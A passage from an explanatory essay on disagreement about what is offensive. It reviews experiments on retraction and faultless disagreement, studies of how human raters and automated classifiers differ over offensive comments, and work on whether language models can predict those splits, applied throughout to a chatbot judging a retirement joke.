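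So the purpose of the question can change how people judge the same remark. If the colleague turns out to have written the joke, "Was the model's answer right?" and "Did the model do well with what it had been told?" may have different answers, and a user who asks "Were you wrong?" could mean either.

### Taking it back in public

Most of these stories involve a private chat in which little depends on whether anyone retracts. Almagro and colleagues suspected that people expect more from public statements. In one of their stories, a former basketball player calls the newcomer Luka Dončić a lousy player, either on a prime-time television show or at a friend's house. Dončić then becomes one of the league's best players, and the speaker changes his mind. In another version, the speaker instead makes a more factual claim about how slowly Dončić moves sideways. Participants rated whether the audience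 might ask the speaker to retract and whether he should do so.

The first study had 69 Spanish students, and the second used three of the four stories with 361 Spanish speakers. In the larger study, ratings of whether the speaker should retract averaged about 5.2 across the public versions and 4.8 across the private ones. The difference was statistically reliable but modest, and for the evaluative remark in one story, the private version got the higher rating. Ratings were also slightly higher for evaluative remarks than for factual ones in the larger study, but not reliably so in the smaller one.

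Publicity can't be the main reason these ratings are so much higher than Kneer's, since even the private versions scored above the midpoint. The question was milder, because "should" is weaker than "required". The stories also differ, since only John's taste changed in the fish stick story, while in the Dončić story later seasons made the basketball player's judgment look foolish. Almagro and colleagues intended the evaluative stories to involve a change of standards, but the Dončić story looks at least partly like the discovery of a mistake. They do not claim that their results support relativism.

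They also warn that participants may have confused retracting with apologising. Words for the two often appear together in large collections of English and Spanish text, and someone might want a speaker to take back a remark that was true but unkind. The researchers deliberately left any mention of harm out of their stories because people probably demand retraction more often when a remark is offensive. That was sensible for their purposes, but the stories therefore lack the feature that matters most in a dispute about an offensive joke.

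Wyatt and Ulatowski distinguish between predicting that people will think a speaker must retract and predicting that they will think the speaker may refuse. Better experiments would ask the same participants about both. Experiments on the word "offensive" could also vary whether the facts or the standard had changed, specify whose standard was at issue, and ask separately whether the speaker owed anyone an apology.

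### When a user asks a model to withdraw a verdict

If the user tells the model that the colleague wrote the joke herself, the case resembles the control version of the Boston story, in which Sally says outright that Joe is in Boston. New information then shows that her claim was false, and people think it appropriate to take it back. If the colleague's authorship makes the joke inoffensive, the model can say that it was wrong without appealing to a theory of taste.

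A change in the office's standard is harder to handle. Going by the fish stick results, most people would not call the old verdict false or insist that the model withdraw it. The model could say that its old answer was right by the office's standard at the time, and give a new answer based on the current one. But moral words may not work like "delicious". In an example Zeman mentions, Albert said as a child that torturing mice for fun was not wrong, and now retracts it. It would be very odd for the adult Albert to insist that his claim was true at the time. Someone who once called jokes about older colleagues harmless, but no longer laughs at them, may likewise want to retract that verdict.

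Often nothing has changed, and the user just repeats that the joke isn't offensive. The closest match in these experiments is the version in which the speaker has liked fish sticks, sandcastles or salmon all along and somebody tells him to take his praise back anyway. Agreement with that demand averaged 1.30 out of 7, the lowest figure in Kneer's table. The comparison is imperfect, because John is the authority on his own tastes and the model is no authority on the party. Still, the results give no support to the idea that a speaker should withdraw a claim merely because someone demands it. (All the speakers in these stories are people, too, and users may expect something different from a chatbot.)

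A user who says "take that back" may also want an apology, since the model has just called his joke offensive. The model can apologise for being blunt without changing its verdict. It can also drop the subject and offer another joke, much as Sally can withdraw her remark about Boston without admitting that it was false. Saying "You're right, it isn't offensive" goes further because, as Zeman points out, denying an earlier claim is a new assertion as well as a retraction. The model therefore needs a reason to think the denial is true.

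## When do people think that both sides can be right?

The user has said "it isn't" three times, and the model has kept its "yes". Philosophers who write about faultless disagreement mostly rely on their own sense of whether one side in such a dispute must be mistaken. Psychologists have put the question to other people. In the usual experiment, participants learn that two people disagree and say whether at least one of them has to be wrong. Researchers call "yes" the objectivist answer and "no" the relativist one. (This is looser than MacFarlane's use of "relativist". A contextualist also thinks that both people can be right, and would count as a relativist here.)

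### Bank robbery and pyjamas

In *The psychology of meta-ethics*, Goodwin and Darley (2008) gave 50 Princeton students 26 statements about facts, morals, social conventions and tastes. The students rated how much they agreed with each statement and classified it as true, false or an opinion. The experimenter then picked five statements that the student felt strongly about and said that an earlier participant had disagreed. The student could reply that the other person was surely mistaken, that possibly neither of them was mistaken, or that the student might be mistaken.

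Goodwin and Darley combined the two answers into a score from 1 to 3. Students scored 3 if they called a statement true and thought anyone who denied it was mistaken, and 1 if they called it an opinion and thought neither side had to be mistaken. Facts averaged 2.91, morals 2.56, conventions 2.00 and tastes 1.34. In a second experiment, 76 people, nearly all of them Princeton students, first said whether there could be a correct answer about each statement's truth. The order was the same, though morals (2.60) no longer differed reliably from facts (2.70).

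These averages hide large differences within each group, as some of the answers from the second experiment show:

| Statement | Kind | Said there can be a correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Boston is further north than Los Angeles. | Fact | 97% |
| Robbing a bank to pay for an expensive holiday is morally bad. | Moral | 83% |
| Consciously discriminating against someone because of race is morally wrong. | Moral | 79% |
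| Talking loudly and constantly to your neighbour during a lecture is permissible. | Convention | 74% |
| Giving anonymously is good. | Moral | 51% |
| Wearing pyjamas and a bathrobe to a seminar is wrong. | Convention | 36% |
| Abortion is permissible, in the case described. | Moral | 22% |
| Frank Sinatra was a better singer than Michael Bolton. | Taste | 17% |

Only 9 of the 76 participants gave the same answer for all eight moral statements, so most people don't seem to have a general view about whether moral questions have correct answers. Answers also differed widely between the two conventions, perhaps because loud talking spoils the lecture for other people, while pyjamas only look odd.

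Later writers often report that 70 percent of answers about morals were objectivist. That figure comes from the second experiment, in which 107 of 152 responses got the top score for objectivity. In the first experiment, only 50 of 100 did. Both experiments used moral statements that participants felt strongly about, and people who agreed more strongly with a statement tended to treat it as more objective. The figure is therefore probably lower for an ordinary moral dispute.

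In 17 of the 100 moral responses in the first experiment, a student called a statement an opinion and also said that anyone who disagreed was surely mistaken. This may be confused, but a user who tells the model "that's just your opinion" may likewise think that the opinion is wrong, rather than that both sides can be right.

### Classmates, warriors and extraterrestrials

Sarkissian, Park and colleagues, in *Folk Moral Relativism*, suspected that people say at most one side can be right because they imagine two speakers much like themselves. They compared this to how "January is a winter month" seems simply true until someone from Australia, where January is a summer month, joins the conversation.

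To test the idea, the researchers told 223 students at Baruch College in New York about Dylan, who tries out an expensive new knife by stabbing a passerby. One of the participant's classmates thinks this was wrong, and another person thinks it was permissible. For some participants, that other person was Sam, an ordinary student at their college. For others, it was a Mamilon, from an isolated warrior tribe in the Amazon, or a Pentar, an extraterrestrial whose main goal is to fill the universe with equilateral pentagons. Participants rated from 1 to 7 how strongly they agreed that at least one of the two had to be wrong. Agreement averaged 5.4 for Sam, 4.4 for the Mamilon and 3.2 for the Pentar.

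The same pattern was weaker among 151 students in Singapore. When 61 American students read all three versions, they still answered them differently, so they apparently didn't see this as inconsistent.

Another of the studies bears on whether a verdict should follow the setting or the person judging. Sarkissian and colleagues varied the culprit as well as the judge, replacing Dylan with either a student at the participants' own college in Charleston or one at the University of Algiers. Answers depended on who was judging. The culprit's identity made no overall difference, though answers were especially objectivist when everyone involved was local. This seems to count against the idea that people judge an act by the standards of the place where it happens. But the location had little chance to matter, because stabbing a stranger is as wrong in Algiers as in Charleston. A better test would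 use a joke that suits a comedy night but not a retirement party.

Participants agreed more strongly that one side had to be wrong when the dispute was factual, such as whether Napoleon rode into battle on a horse or flew there in a helicopter. Agreement averaged 5.5 for factual disputes and 3.3 for moral ones, so participants weren't simply accepting whatever a Mamilon believes out of politeness.

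In the last study, 90 students considered disputes between a classmate and a Mamilon. Some rated whether at least one belief had to be *incorrect*, and others rated whether at least one person had to lack *good reason* for their belief. For moral disputes, the first question averaged 2.93 and the second 4.4. The students mostly allowed that both beliefs could be correct, but leaned slightly towards saying that somebody had no good reason for theirs. Wright's definition of faultless disagreement requires that neither side reached its opinion carelessly, so this may not qualify.

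### Saying "no" without calling anyone wrong

The main objection to contextualism relies on the inference that if two people disagree, they can't both be right. In *Moral disagreement and moral semantics*, Khoo and Knobe tested whether ordinary speakers make that inference. In their story, someone says that Dylan did nothing morally wrong, and a listener named Jim responds, "No, Dylan did do something morally wrong." In the first experiment, some participants rated whether one of the two judgments had to be incorrect, and others rated whether it was appropriate for Jim to say "No". In the second, Jim left out the "No", and the others rated whether the two speakers disagreed.

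| Who defends Dylan | First experiment (248 people): one must be incorrect | First experiment: "No" is appropriate | Second experiment (521 people): one must be incorrect | Second experiment: they disagree |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone from Jim's culture | 5.1 | 5.6 | 5.4 | 6.0 |
| A member of an Amazonian tribe | 4.4 | 5.0 | 4.7 | 5.8 |
| An extraterrestrial | 3.8 | 5.4 | 4.2 | 5.8 |

People were less sure that anyone had to be incorrect when the speaker was more unfamiliar, but they still thought that the two disagreed. In a third experiment, with 299 people, the same gap between seeing a disagreement and thinking that someone had to be incorrect appeared when an extraterrestrial defended the stabbing. It did not reliably appear when an extraterrestrial said that Napoleon went into battle on a helicopter.

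The averages of 3.8 and 4.2 are close to the midpoint of the scale, so participants as a group were undecided or divided about whether Jim and the extraterrestrial were both right. This is still a problem for the objection to contextualism, because if disagreement plainly required a mistake, the two ratings should have fallen together.

Khoo and Knobe suggest that people disagree when they make incompatible proposals about what to take for granted in their conversation. If Cody says "Let's get a coffee" and Sally says "No, let's get a beer", they disagree, although neither has said anything true or false. This view is close to Karczewska's idea that a "no" stops shared commitments from taking effect.

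A model could likewise say "No, I'd still leave the joke out" without meaning that the user has made an error, but the user may not hear it that way. When both speakers came from the same culture, people tended to think both that "No" was appropriate and that somebody was incorrect.

### Nightingales and Brussels sprouts

People are much more willing to accept two answers about beauty. In *Can Folk Aesthetics ground Aesthetic Realism?*, Cova and Pain gave 30 people in Paris fifteen disputes between Agathe and Ulrich, friends from different cultures. In one, the two hear a nightingale, and Agathe says its singing is beautiful while Ulrich says it isn't. Participants could answer that one of them was right, that both were right, that both were wrong, or that it made no sense to speak of correctness because everyone is entitled to an opinion. In factual disputes, such as whether Proust wrote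 *In Search of Lost Time*, most people thought that one side was right. They rarely thought so in disputes about beauty, and not reliably more often than in disputes about whether Brussels sprouts taste good.

Another 30 people gave similar answers about "ugly". A further 20 thought of a work of art they found beautiful and imagined meeting someone who didn't. Only two of them said that one side was right and the other wrong.

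Cova, Olivola and colleagues (2019), in *De Pulchritudine non est Disputandum?*, repeated this last test with 2,392 people in 19 countries. Seven percent said that only one side was correct, 41 percent said that both were, and 52 percent said that neither was, because the idea of correctness didn't apply. The share choosing only one side ranged from about 5 percent in Europe to 22 percent in the Indian and Indonesian samples. East Asians tended to prefer "both", and South Americans "neither".

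Whether people answer "both" or "neither" matters for theories of truth. Contextualists and relativists can explain why both people would be correct, but "neither" fits expressivism better, because expressivists hold that calling something beautiful only expresses a feeling.

With the original wording, someone might choose "everyone is entitled to his own opinion" out of tolerance while thinking that Ulrich has no ear for music. The larger study dropped that phrase and still found little support for a single correct answer.

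People may not treat "offensive" the way they treat "ugly", however, because calling something offensive often condemns what somebody did. James Beebe reports that a 2012 study by Goodwin and Darley found people more objectivist about statements condemning wrongdoing than about statements recommending good conduct.

Zeman adds in *Disagreement, Retraction, and the Importance of Perspective* that these experiments assume each speaker is speaking from a personal point of view. That assumption is fair when people disagree about a nightingale, but a user who says "it isn't offensive" may mean that the colleague won't mind, and the model's "yes" may mean that she will. Most people would presumably say that one of those predictions has to be wrong.

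### What did participants think the question was?

If someone tells you that firing a gun into a crowded street isn't wrong, you might conclude that they have appalling values, or you might wonder whether they were thinking of a police officer stopping a terrorist. If you assume they were thinking of the officer, you can say "neither of us need be mistaken" without making any claim about moral truth, because the two of you had different events in mind.

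Goodwin and Darley foresaw this problem. They asked participants to explain each disagreement, and excluded 7 of 102 responses from the first experiment because the explanation showed such a misreading. Bush and Moss (2020), in *Misunderstanding Metaethics*, coded 100 of those explanations and found that only 41 percent clearly attributed the disagreement to different moral attitudes. Another 44 percent attributed it to something else, and 15 percent were unclear. Interpreting a one-line explanation takes judgment, but the gap between the two counts is large enough to suggest that the first experiment measured people's views about moral truth rather poorly.

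Bush and Moss point out another way to misread the question. Someone may believe that needless insults are wrong everywhere, and so that a gesture is wrong in a country where it is insulting and harmless in one where it isn't. This person might well say that people from the two countries can both be right about the gesture, even though they apply the same standard to both countries and only the facts differ. A participant who says that a joke is offensive in one office and fine in another may be reasoning the same way.

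Studies designed to avoid such problems have moved the results in different directions. Sousa, Allard and colleagues (2021), in *Folk moral objectivism*, changed the design of the extraterrestrial experiment and, in one study, varied whether the alien could understand the harmful act. With these changes, they found high rates of objectivism. Moss, Montealegre and colleagues (2025), in *Signaling (in)tolerance*, find this a convincing challenge to the earlier result. On their reading, participants in the original experiment excused the alien because they assumed it didn't understand what stabbing does to a person.

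Pölzler and Wright (2019), in *Anti-Realist Pluralism*, also built a new measure to meet the criticisms. Moss and colleagues cite this study among recent work in which people treated moral issues as relative more often than as objective. Both results could be sound, since answers vary widely between moral issues. For example, people may respond differently to an alien who defends an obvious cruelty than to a neighbour who defends assisted dying.

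Moss and colleagues propose that people say "you can both be right" partly to show that they tolerate disagreement. In their studies, people who gave relativist answers seemed more tolerant, more empathic and of better character than people who gave objectivist ones, but less morally serious. Participants changed their own answers when asked to respond in whatever way would most impress someone who agreed or disagreed with them. But just telling participants that such a person would evaluate them had no effect. People evidently know how these answers make them look, but the evidence that they choose them for that reason is weaker.

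In Goodwin and Darley's 2012 study, as Moss and colleagues describe it, people were more objectivist about a moral issue when they were led to believe that more people agreed about it. They may have taken wide agreement as evidence of an objective truth, which isn't unreasonable, or they may have found it easier to be intolerant when many others seemed to share their view. Either way, a user who believes that the whole office enjoys jokes about age will probably be more willing to call the model mistaken than one who knows that the office is divided.

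### Is there anything to be right about?

None of this evidence is about offensive jokes, so applying it to them takes some guesswork. A joke that expresses contempt for someone's race is probably closest to the statement about racial discrimination, and most people would expect a dispute about it to have a right answer. A dispute over whether a line about a coal-fired computer is too much for a retirement speech seems closer to the question about pyjamas, on which people were divided. If the complaint is only that the line is crass, the example of the singers may be the nearest comparison.

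The user and the colleague may classify their dispute differently. She may see the joke as another example of how the office treats older staff, and so as a moral matter, while he may see it as a question of humour. They then disagree about whether the joke is offensive and also about whether that question has a right answer. A model that calls offensiveness "a matter of opinion" takes his side on the second question, even if the answer was meant to be neutral, and a model that says one of them must be mistaken takes her side.

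How people argue may also affect whether they think both sides can be right. In a 2017 study that Moss and colleagues discuss, Fisher and colleagues found that people were less inclined to think that moral issues have a single correct answer after a cooperative conversation than after a competitive one. If the same is true of conversations with chatbots, a chatbot that argues to win may leave the user more convinced that one of them must be wrong.

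None of the speakers in these experiments was an AI, and it isn't clear which of them a chatbot most resembles. It writes much like Sam, but some users may think of it as closer to a Pentar. Going by the original extraterrestrial experiment, those users should be more willing to say that they and the model can both be right. Work by Sousa and colleagues suggests that they may say this because they think a machine can't be expected to know what it is like to be teased at your own leaving party. A user who thinks this is excusing the model's "yes" without accepting that it is correct by some other standard.

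An experiment could separate these possibilities by attributing the same objection to either a coworker or a chatbot, then asking participants whether anyone must be wrong and whether the objector understood the joke. It could also vary what the chatbot says next. If people judge chatbots as they judge each other, "you may both be right" will sound tolerant to the user, though perhaps not to the colleague. Moss and colleagues expect people to doubt the commitment of an ally who is relaxed about disagreement. If the chatbot had earlier told the colleague that the joke was offensive, she may feel that it has abandoned her.

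## How far do people differ over what is offensive, and why?

Researchers made up the disputes about Dylan and the nightingale to ask whether both sides might be right. Ratings of real online comments show how often people disagree. AI companies and researchers pay people to rate how offensive these comments are, mainly to train programs that detect offensive language. They used to keep only the majority's answer, but many now publish every rater's answer, which lets others study who disagrees with whom.

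### Twenty-one countries

In *Disentangling Perceptions of Offensiveness*, Davani, Díaz and colleagues (2023) asked 4,309 people in 21 countries to rate social media comments on a five-point scale from "not offensive at all" to "extremely offensive". They grouped the countries into eight regions, and at least three people from every region rated each of the 4,554 comments. Earlier raters had disagreed about many of the comments, so the results probably overstate how much people differ over ordinary posts.

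With the bottom of the scale counted as 0, average offensiveness ratings ranged from 0.80 in both Oceania and the region that includes China and Japan to 1.19 in the Arab countries. Ratings differed reliably in 25 of the 28 pairs of regions. Giving half of the raters a definition of "extremely offensive" narrowed the differences between regions but didn't remove them.

Still, where people live only weakly predicts how they will react. Differences between individuals accounted for 39.5 percent of the variation in ratings, compared with 2.9 percent for countries and 0.7 percent for regions. Knowing that a user lives in Brazil rather than New Zealand would help a model only slightly in guessing whether they will mind a joke.

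The figure for individuals reflects how much higher some people's ratings are than others' across all comments. Some of these people may have a lower threshold for calling a comment offensive, while others may just use the top of the scale more readily, so the figure doesn't measure only differences in standards.

The raters also filled in a questionnaire about six moral concerns. Two of these, Care (sparing people physical and emotional damage) and Purity (avoiding bodily and spiritual degradation), helped to explain the differences between regions. Davani and colleagues conclude that calling language offensive is a moral judgment shaped by culture. That seems plausible, but the effects were small. Someone who scored a full point above their country's average on Care gave ratings only 0.14 points higher, and for Purity the difference was 0.05. Other factors must explain most of the differences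 in strictness between people in the same country.

### What raters believe

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021), an earlier American study, found stronger links with more specific beliefs. The researchers asked 641 people to rate 15 posts and then measured their attitudes. Five posts were hostile to Black people but contained no swearing, five used African American English, and five contained swear words but didn't insult any group.

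People who scored higher on a scale of racist beliefs rated anti-Black posts as less offensive, with a correlation of −0.51 (−1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). People who believed more strongly that hate speech harms its targets rated those posts as more offensive, with a correlation of 0.45. The rater's race mattered less. Black raters gave these posts an average of 3.85 on a five-point scale, and white raters gave them 3.59.

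Conservative raters were more lenient than liberals about the anti-Black posts but stricter about posts that were in African American English or contained swearing. So raters can't be ranked simply by how easily they take offense. They seem to give different weight to different features of a post.

Software can also reflect such beliefs. Sap and colleagues found that Perspective API, a popular program for scoring toxic language, rated anti-Black posts more like people with high racist-belief scores than like people with low ones. Later researchers have looked beyond the United States, as Davani's team did, and have asked whether people or models can predict what someone else will find offensive.

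### Predicting what opponents will mind

A user who asks about a joke often wants to know how other people will take it. *Vicarious Offense and Noise Audit of Offensive Speech Classifiers* (Weerasooriya, Zampieri and colleagues, 2023) tested how well Americans can predict this across political lines. The study used 2,310 YouTube comments on videos from CNN, Fox News and MSNBC, including 600 that mentioned abortion and 600 that mentioned guns. About 20 people rated each comment, including at least six Democrats, six Republicans and six Independents. Raters said whether they found the comment offensive and whether people in the other two groups would. The paper calls this prediction about other groups *vicarious offence*.

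The table uses Cohen's kappa, a measure of agreement on which 1 is perfect and 0 is what chance would produce.

| Whose answers the researchers compared | General politics | Abortion | Guns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Republicans and Democrats | 0.34 | 0.05 | −0.01 |
| Democrats and Independents | 0.43 | 0.03 | −0.04 |
| Independents and Republicans | 0.39 | 0.36 | −0.03 |
| Democrats, and what Republicans predicted for them | 0.38 | −0.05 | −0.02 |
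| Republicans, and what Democrats predicted for them | 0.37 | −0.01 | 0.00 |
| What Independents and Republicans each predicted for Democrats | 0.44 | 0.57 | 0.10 |

On abortion, Independents and Republicans agreed fairly well about what would offend Democrats, but neither group's predictions were better than chance. Raters can therefore agree and still be wrong, and a model that learned from these raters would probably repeat their mistake.

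The gun results are harder to interpret. If politics alone explained them, Independents would probably agree at least somewhat with one of the parties. Kappa can also be low when nearly all the comments get the same answer, so these figures may exaggerate how much the groups disagree.

Weerasooriya and colleagues also compared nine automatic moderation programs on three million comments. They call this a *noise audit* because it measures how much the programs differ without deciding which is right. On a version of kappa for more than two judges, agreement was between 0.22 and 0.27. Nearly half of the comments were flagged by no program, about 17.5 percent by exactly one, and only 0.03 percent by all nine. Whether many comments were flagged would therefore depend on which program a website used. Eight of the nine had the same basic design but were trained on different rated posts, so much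 of the disagreement probably came from the ratings. These programs are far simpler than current chatbots, which may agree with one another more.

### Why two raters give different answers

Raters can disagree without having different standards. *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) lists differences between raters, problems in the text, unclear instructions and randomness as causes of disagreement. *Beyond Consensus* (2026) describes a similar list by Sandri and colleagues: sloppy rating, ambiguity, missing information and subjectivity. Sandri's team found that subjectivity was the main cause for offensive language. Carelessness can't explain all disagreement, because *Agreeing to Disagree* (2021) found that comments with low agreement were still useful for training programs to detect offensive language, which they would not be if their ratings were random.

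People who disagree about whether a comment is offensive may share the same standard but understand the comment differently, as when one takes it as sarcasm and the other takes it literally. Raters for *ToxiREX* (2026), a collection of toxic comments shown in context, reviewed their disagreements. They had originally chosen identical answers for between 34 and 82 percent of comments, depending on the question. After they corrected errors and counted compatible answers as agreement, the figure was at least 72 percent for every question. Most of the remaining disagreements were "subjective", usually because the raters had understood the comment differently.

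In *Not All Subjectivity Is the Same!*, Khurana, van der Meer and colleagues (2026) distinguish two reasons people disagree about whether a sentence is offensive. "I will take this bitch out" could be a threat to a woman or a plan to walk a dog, and knowing more about the situation would show which is meant. "I hate boomers" has a clear meaning, but people can still disagree about whether boomers are a group that hate speech can target. They argue that a model should identify the possible readings of the first sentence and the different perspectives on the second.

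Researchers can test for each cause. To catch careless raters, Davani's team included five harmless sentences, such as "Ditto to everything said here", and excluded anyone who rated one of them as offensive. Asking the same person again a week later would also help. If the text may be ambiguous, researchers can ask raters what they took it to mean. If raters lack context, researchers can supply it and see whether the disagreement shrinks. Davani's team told raters that offensiveness might depend on a context they weren't getting, so some of the differences in that study may come from raters imagining different situations. The best evidence that people's standards differ is disagreement that persists among attentive people who agree about the meaning and the facts.

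### A 60–40 split with three causes

*Quantifying and Predicting Disagreement in Graded Human Ratings* (Zhang and Çöltekin, 2026) gives a real example of a comment criticising men who use insulting names for their girlfriends. Three of its five raters called it not offensive and two called it offensive, perhaps because it quotes the insults.

To measure such splits, Zhang and Çöltekin divide the ratings into low, middle and high, and calculate an Opposition Index:

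Index = 2 × min(P_low, P_high) × (1 − P_mid)

Each P is the share of raters in that part of the scale. For the comment about girlfriends, the index is 2 × 0.4 × 1 = 0.8, close to the maximum of 1. If 30 percent of raters had chosen the bottom of the scale, 30 percent the top and 40 percent the middle, the index would be 2 × 0.3 × 0.6 = 0.36. The index works well for distinguishing two opposed groups from mostly lukewarm raters, but it doesn't show why the groups disagree.

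Suppose that 100 people see the retirement joke, and 60 call it offensive while 40 don't. Perhaps only 20 of them read it, and all 20 found it offensive. The other 80 clicked at random, which added about 40 answers to each side. If the survey had included five harmless sentences with yes-or-no answers, a random clicker would have had a 1 in 32 chance of answering them all correctly, so only two or three of the 80 would have passed. About 94 percent of those who passed would have called the joke offensive.

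Or perhaps everyone read it carefully and had the same standard, that teasing a colleague about her age is offensive unless she is in on the joke. The survey didn't identify the writer, so 60 people assumed that it was the user and 40 assumed that it was the colleague. All 100 would agree if they knew who wrote it.

Alternatively, everyone may have known that the user wrote the joke without asking her. Sixty thought any dig at her age made it offensive, and 40 thought it would have to be cruel. In that case, asking them again more carefully would produce the same split.

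| Cause | Result of a better survey | A suitable answer to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Most raters clicked at random | About 94 to 6 | "Yes. Nearly everyone who read it found it offensive." |
| Raters imagined different authors | 100 to 0, one way or the other | "Did she write it, or does she know about it?" |
| Raters had different thresholds | Still 60 to 40 | "People are divided. Some mind any joke about her age, and others mind only cruel ones." |

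Telling the user that people are divided would be misleading in the first case and unhelpful in the second. It would be accurate in the third, but the model would still have to decide whether to judge the content as well, and by which standard. Disagreement in real surveys will often come from a mixture of all three causes.

*Subjective Crowd Disagreements for Subjective Data* (Weerasooriya, Luger and colleagues, 2023) reports that most collections of ratings have only three to ten raters for each item. If 20 percent of the population would find a comment offensive, a random group of five will split three to two, in one direction or the other, about a quarter of the time. Many published 60–40 splits may therefore be due to chance in which raters were chosen.

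### Can models predict these splits?

Models can estimate a group's average reaction fairly well. In *From Fallback to Frontline*, Amin, Tian and colleagues (2026) used 120 online comments, each rated toxic or not by at least 50 people from the relevant gender group. They asked models and other people what percentage of the group would find each comment toxic. A model's single estimate for women was about as accurate as the average of three to five women's own answers.

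That still allows large errors when a group is divided. If 60 percent of women find a comment toxic, one woman's answer gives an estimate of either 0 or 100 percent for that share, with an average squared error of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. Averaging four independent answers cuts this to 0.06, a typical error of about 24 percentage points. A model with errors of that size could easily put the figure at 40 or 80 percent.

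The people in the comparison were even worse, and tended to underestimate how many members of a group would object. But in a separate set of chatbot conversations, the models' errors grew as the groups became smaller or more specific. People also beat most models at predicting which comments men and non-binary people would judge differently. A model may therefore be much better at estimating how Americans in general would react to the retirement joke than how six older colleagues in one office would.

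Amin and colleagues found that switching on a model's reasoning mode could worsen its estimates of how many people would object to a comment, particularly for non-binary people. Its reasoning tended to drift from that question to whether the comment met a definition of toxicity.

*Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (Ni, Fan and colleagues, 2025) compared ordinary chat models with reasoning models that developers had trained on tasks with checkable answers, such as mathematics. The models predicted how raters had divided over hate speech, emotions and the quality of chatbot answers. On items where raters were sharply divided, the reasoning models came closer to the real split than the chat models in only 18 percent of comparisons. But ordinary chat models did better in 70 percent of comparisons when they reasoned step by step before answering, so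 reasoning itself may not be the problem. Ni's team also examined 40 cases where the two kinds of model gave different predictions, and found that the reasoning models mostly answered as if everyone would apply the rating instructions in the same way.

The types of model differed little on hate speech, the closest of these tasks to offensiveness. Without worked examples in the prompt, the average error was 22 percentage points for reasoning models, 21 for chat models that reasoned step by step and 23 for chat models that didn't. The researchers had chosen items on which at least a third of raters disagreed with the majority, so answering "50 percent" every time would have been off by at most 17 points. That comparison is slightly unfair because the models didn't know how the items had been chosen. The reasoning models were from the DeepSeek-R1 family, released in early 2025, and current models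 may do better.

Asking a model how confident it is may not reveal how much people disagree. Ni and colleagues point out that if 60 percent of raters choose a label and 40 percent disagree, a model can predict that label with 100 percent confidence and still be perfectly calibrated by the usual measure, which counts the majority label as correct.

Lu, Ji and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning LLM Uncertainty with Human Disagreement in Subjectivity Analysis*, instead trained models to state a confidence that matches the share of people who agree. They tested a small model, Qwen-3 8B, on 3,057 posts that five people each had rated for offensiveness:

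| Training | Matches the majority's answer | Correlation with the human split | Average error, in percentage points |
|---|---|---|---|
| None for this task | 67% | 0.58 | 27 |
| On majority answers only | 82% | 0.63 | 20 |
| On human disagreement as well | 84% | 0.75 | 16 |

Training on majority answers made the model much better at picking the most common label, but also made it overconfident on posts that raters disagreed about. Training on the raters' disagreement reduced this overconfidence without making the labels less accurate. Each post had only five raters, so the share of raters choosing each label was only a rough estimate.

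Even when a model is well trained, users can find its confidence figures hard to interpret. "I'm 60 percent confident that this joke is offensive" could mean that 60 percent of people would object, which the model might be certain about, or that the model would change its mind if it learned who wrote the joke. Users need to know which meaning is intended before they can do much with the answer.

Programs that use only the text also struggle to predict which comments will divide people. In Zhang and Çöltekin's tests, the best correlations between predicted and actual variation in ratings ranged from about 0.3 to 0.45 across three collections, and the programs often underestimated how opposed people were. Khurana and colleagues reviewed 64 papers on such models and found none that explicitly tested whether a model could recognise the kind of disagreement involved, and none that studied how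 to explain disagreement to users without overwhelming them. So there is little evidence yet on whether models can choose between the three answers in the 60–40 example.

### People who take offence and people who have reason to

Some people use "offensive" to mean that there is good reason to take offence. A model could perfectly predict who takes offence without showing whether they have good reason to. For example, if a company recruited only people with high scores on the racist-beliefs scale from the American study of raters' beliefs, the anti-Black posts would probably get lower ratings, but they would be just as contemptuous of Black people.

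A survey also cannot settle whether the whole office's reactions should count for more than those of the people close to retirement. Davani and colleagues warn that following a culture's values can conflict with treating marginalised groups within it fairly.

Ratings can still help the user find reasons. If several people who object say the colleague has put up with jokes like this for years, the user can check whether that's true. The 40 who didn't mind may not have known about the earlier jokes.

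He would also have to decide what to do about the answer. Weerasooriya and colleagues asked people about general political comments that their own political group had marked as offensive. Democrats and Republicans each thought that only 23 percent of these comments should be banned from social media, and Independents thought that 17 percent should be. Some guests at the party may likewise find the joke offensive without thinking that the user has to cut it.

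## Whose standard does a model's verdict express?

A guest who calls the retirement joke offensive is usually judging it by her own standard, or by one she shares with the people she is talking to. Contextualists tend to start with the speaker's standard and let the conversation shift it. When ChatGPT or Claude calls the joke offensive, it is less obvious whose standard that would be, because one company trained the model, another may have built the app, and the user chose the topic and supplied the facts.

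### Five candidates

The closest thing a model has to its own standard is the pattern in its verdicts. Researchers could find this pattern by changing one feature of the joke at a time, such as its author or its cruelty, and noting when the verdict changes. But the standard can't include every answer the model tends to give. Suppose the model calls the joke offensive, then changes its verdict because the user misspells "computer". If its standard were whatever it tends to answer, the misspelled joke would be inoffensive by that standard, and the model could never make a mistake. So anyone who treats the pattern as a standard has to separate it from the slips, as we do when a strict teacher lets something pass because she is tired.

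A second possibility is that the verdict expresses the developer's standard. Anthropic writes that its constitution for Claude directly shapes the model's behaviour, and Mor, Abend and colleagues, in *Professor Yuval Shany discusses Claude's new constitution in latest article*, say the aim is to instil the values the company wants Claude to follow. On this view, Claude's "yes" is a little like a customs officer's "you can't bring that in", which expresses the law rather than the officer's taste.

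However, a model's behaviour can differ from its company's published standard. OpenAI admits that its models do not yet fully reflect its Model Spec, partly because training can teach behaviour that nobody intended. If the joke is acceptable by the published standard but not by the one the model learned in training, a contextualist needs to know which standard counts before calling the model's "yes" true. The published standard may also be too general to apply. Anthropic explains that by "good values" it does not mean a fixed set of correct values, so there is no list to check a joke about age against.

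The business that deploys the model may have a standard too. Suppose a comedy club and a school build writing assistants on the same model, with different instructions about acceptable jokes. The club's assistant accepts the coal joke and the school's rejects it. OpenAI allows this by letting businesses direct the model within limits it sets, and Anthropic by asking Claude to respect reasonable product decisions without demanding a justification. But users often can't see the instructions. A man who asks the club's assistant whether his speech is offensive could get a "no" that is true by the club's standard but badly misleads him about how his audience will react on Friday.

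The fourth candidate is the user's own standard, which suits a model acting like the waiter who calls a dish delicious for people who like fish. The fifth is the public's standard. In an OpenAI test, people agreed about 80 percent of the time with the rankings GPT-5 Thinking produced when told to apply the Model Spec. That is fairly high, but OpenAI notes that the model had already trained on data about human preferences, which probably influenced how it read the rules. Two people can also agree on which of two answers is better but disagree about how mean a joke must be to count as offensive.

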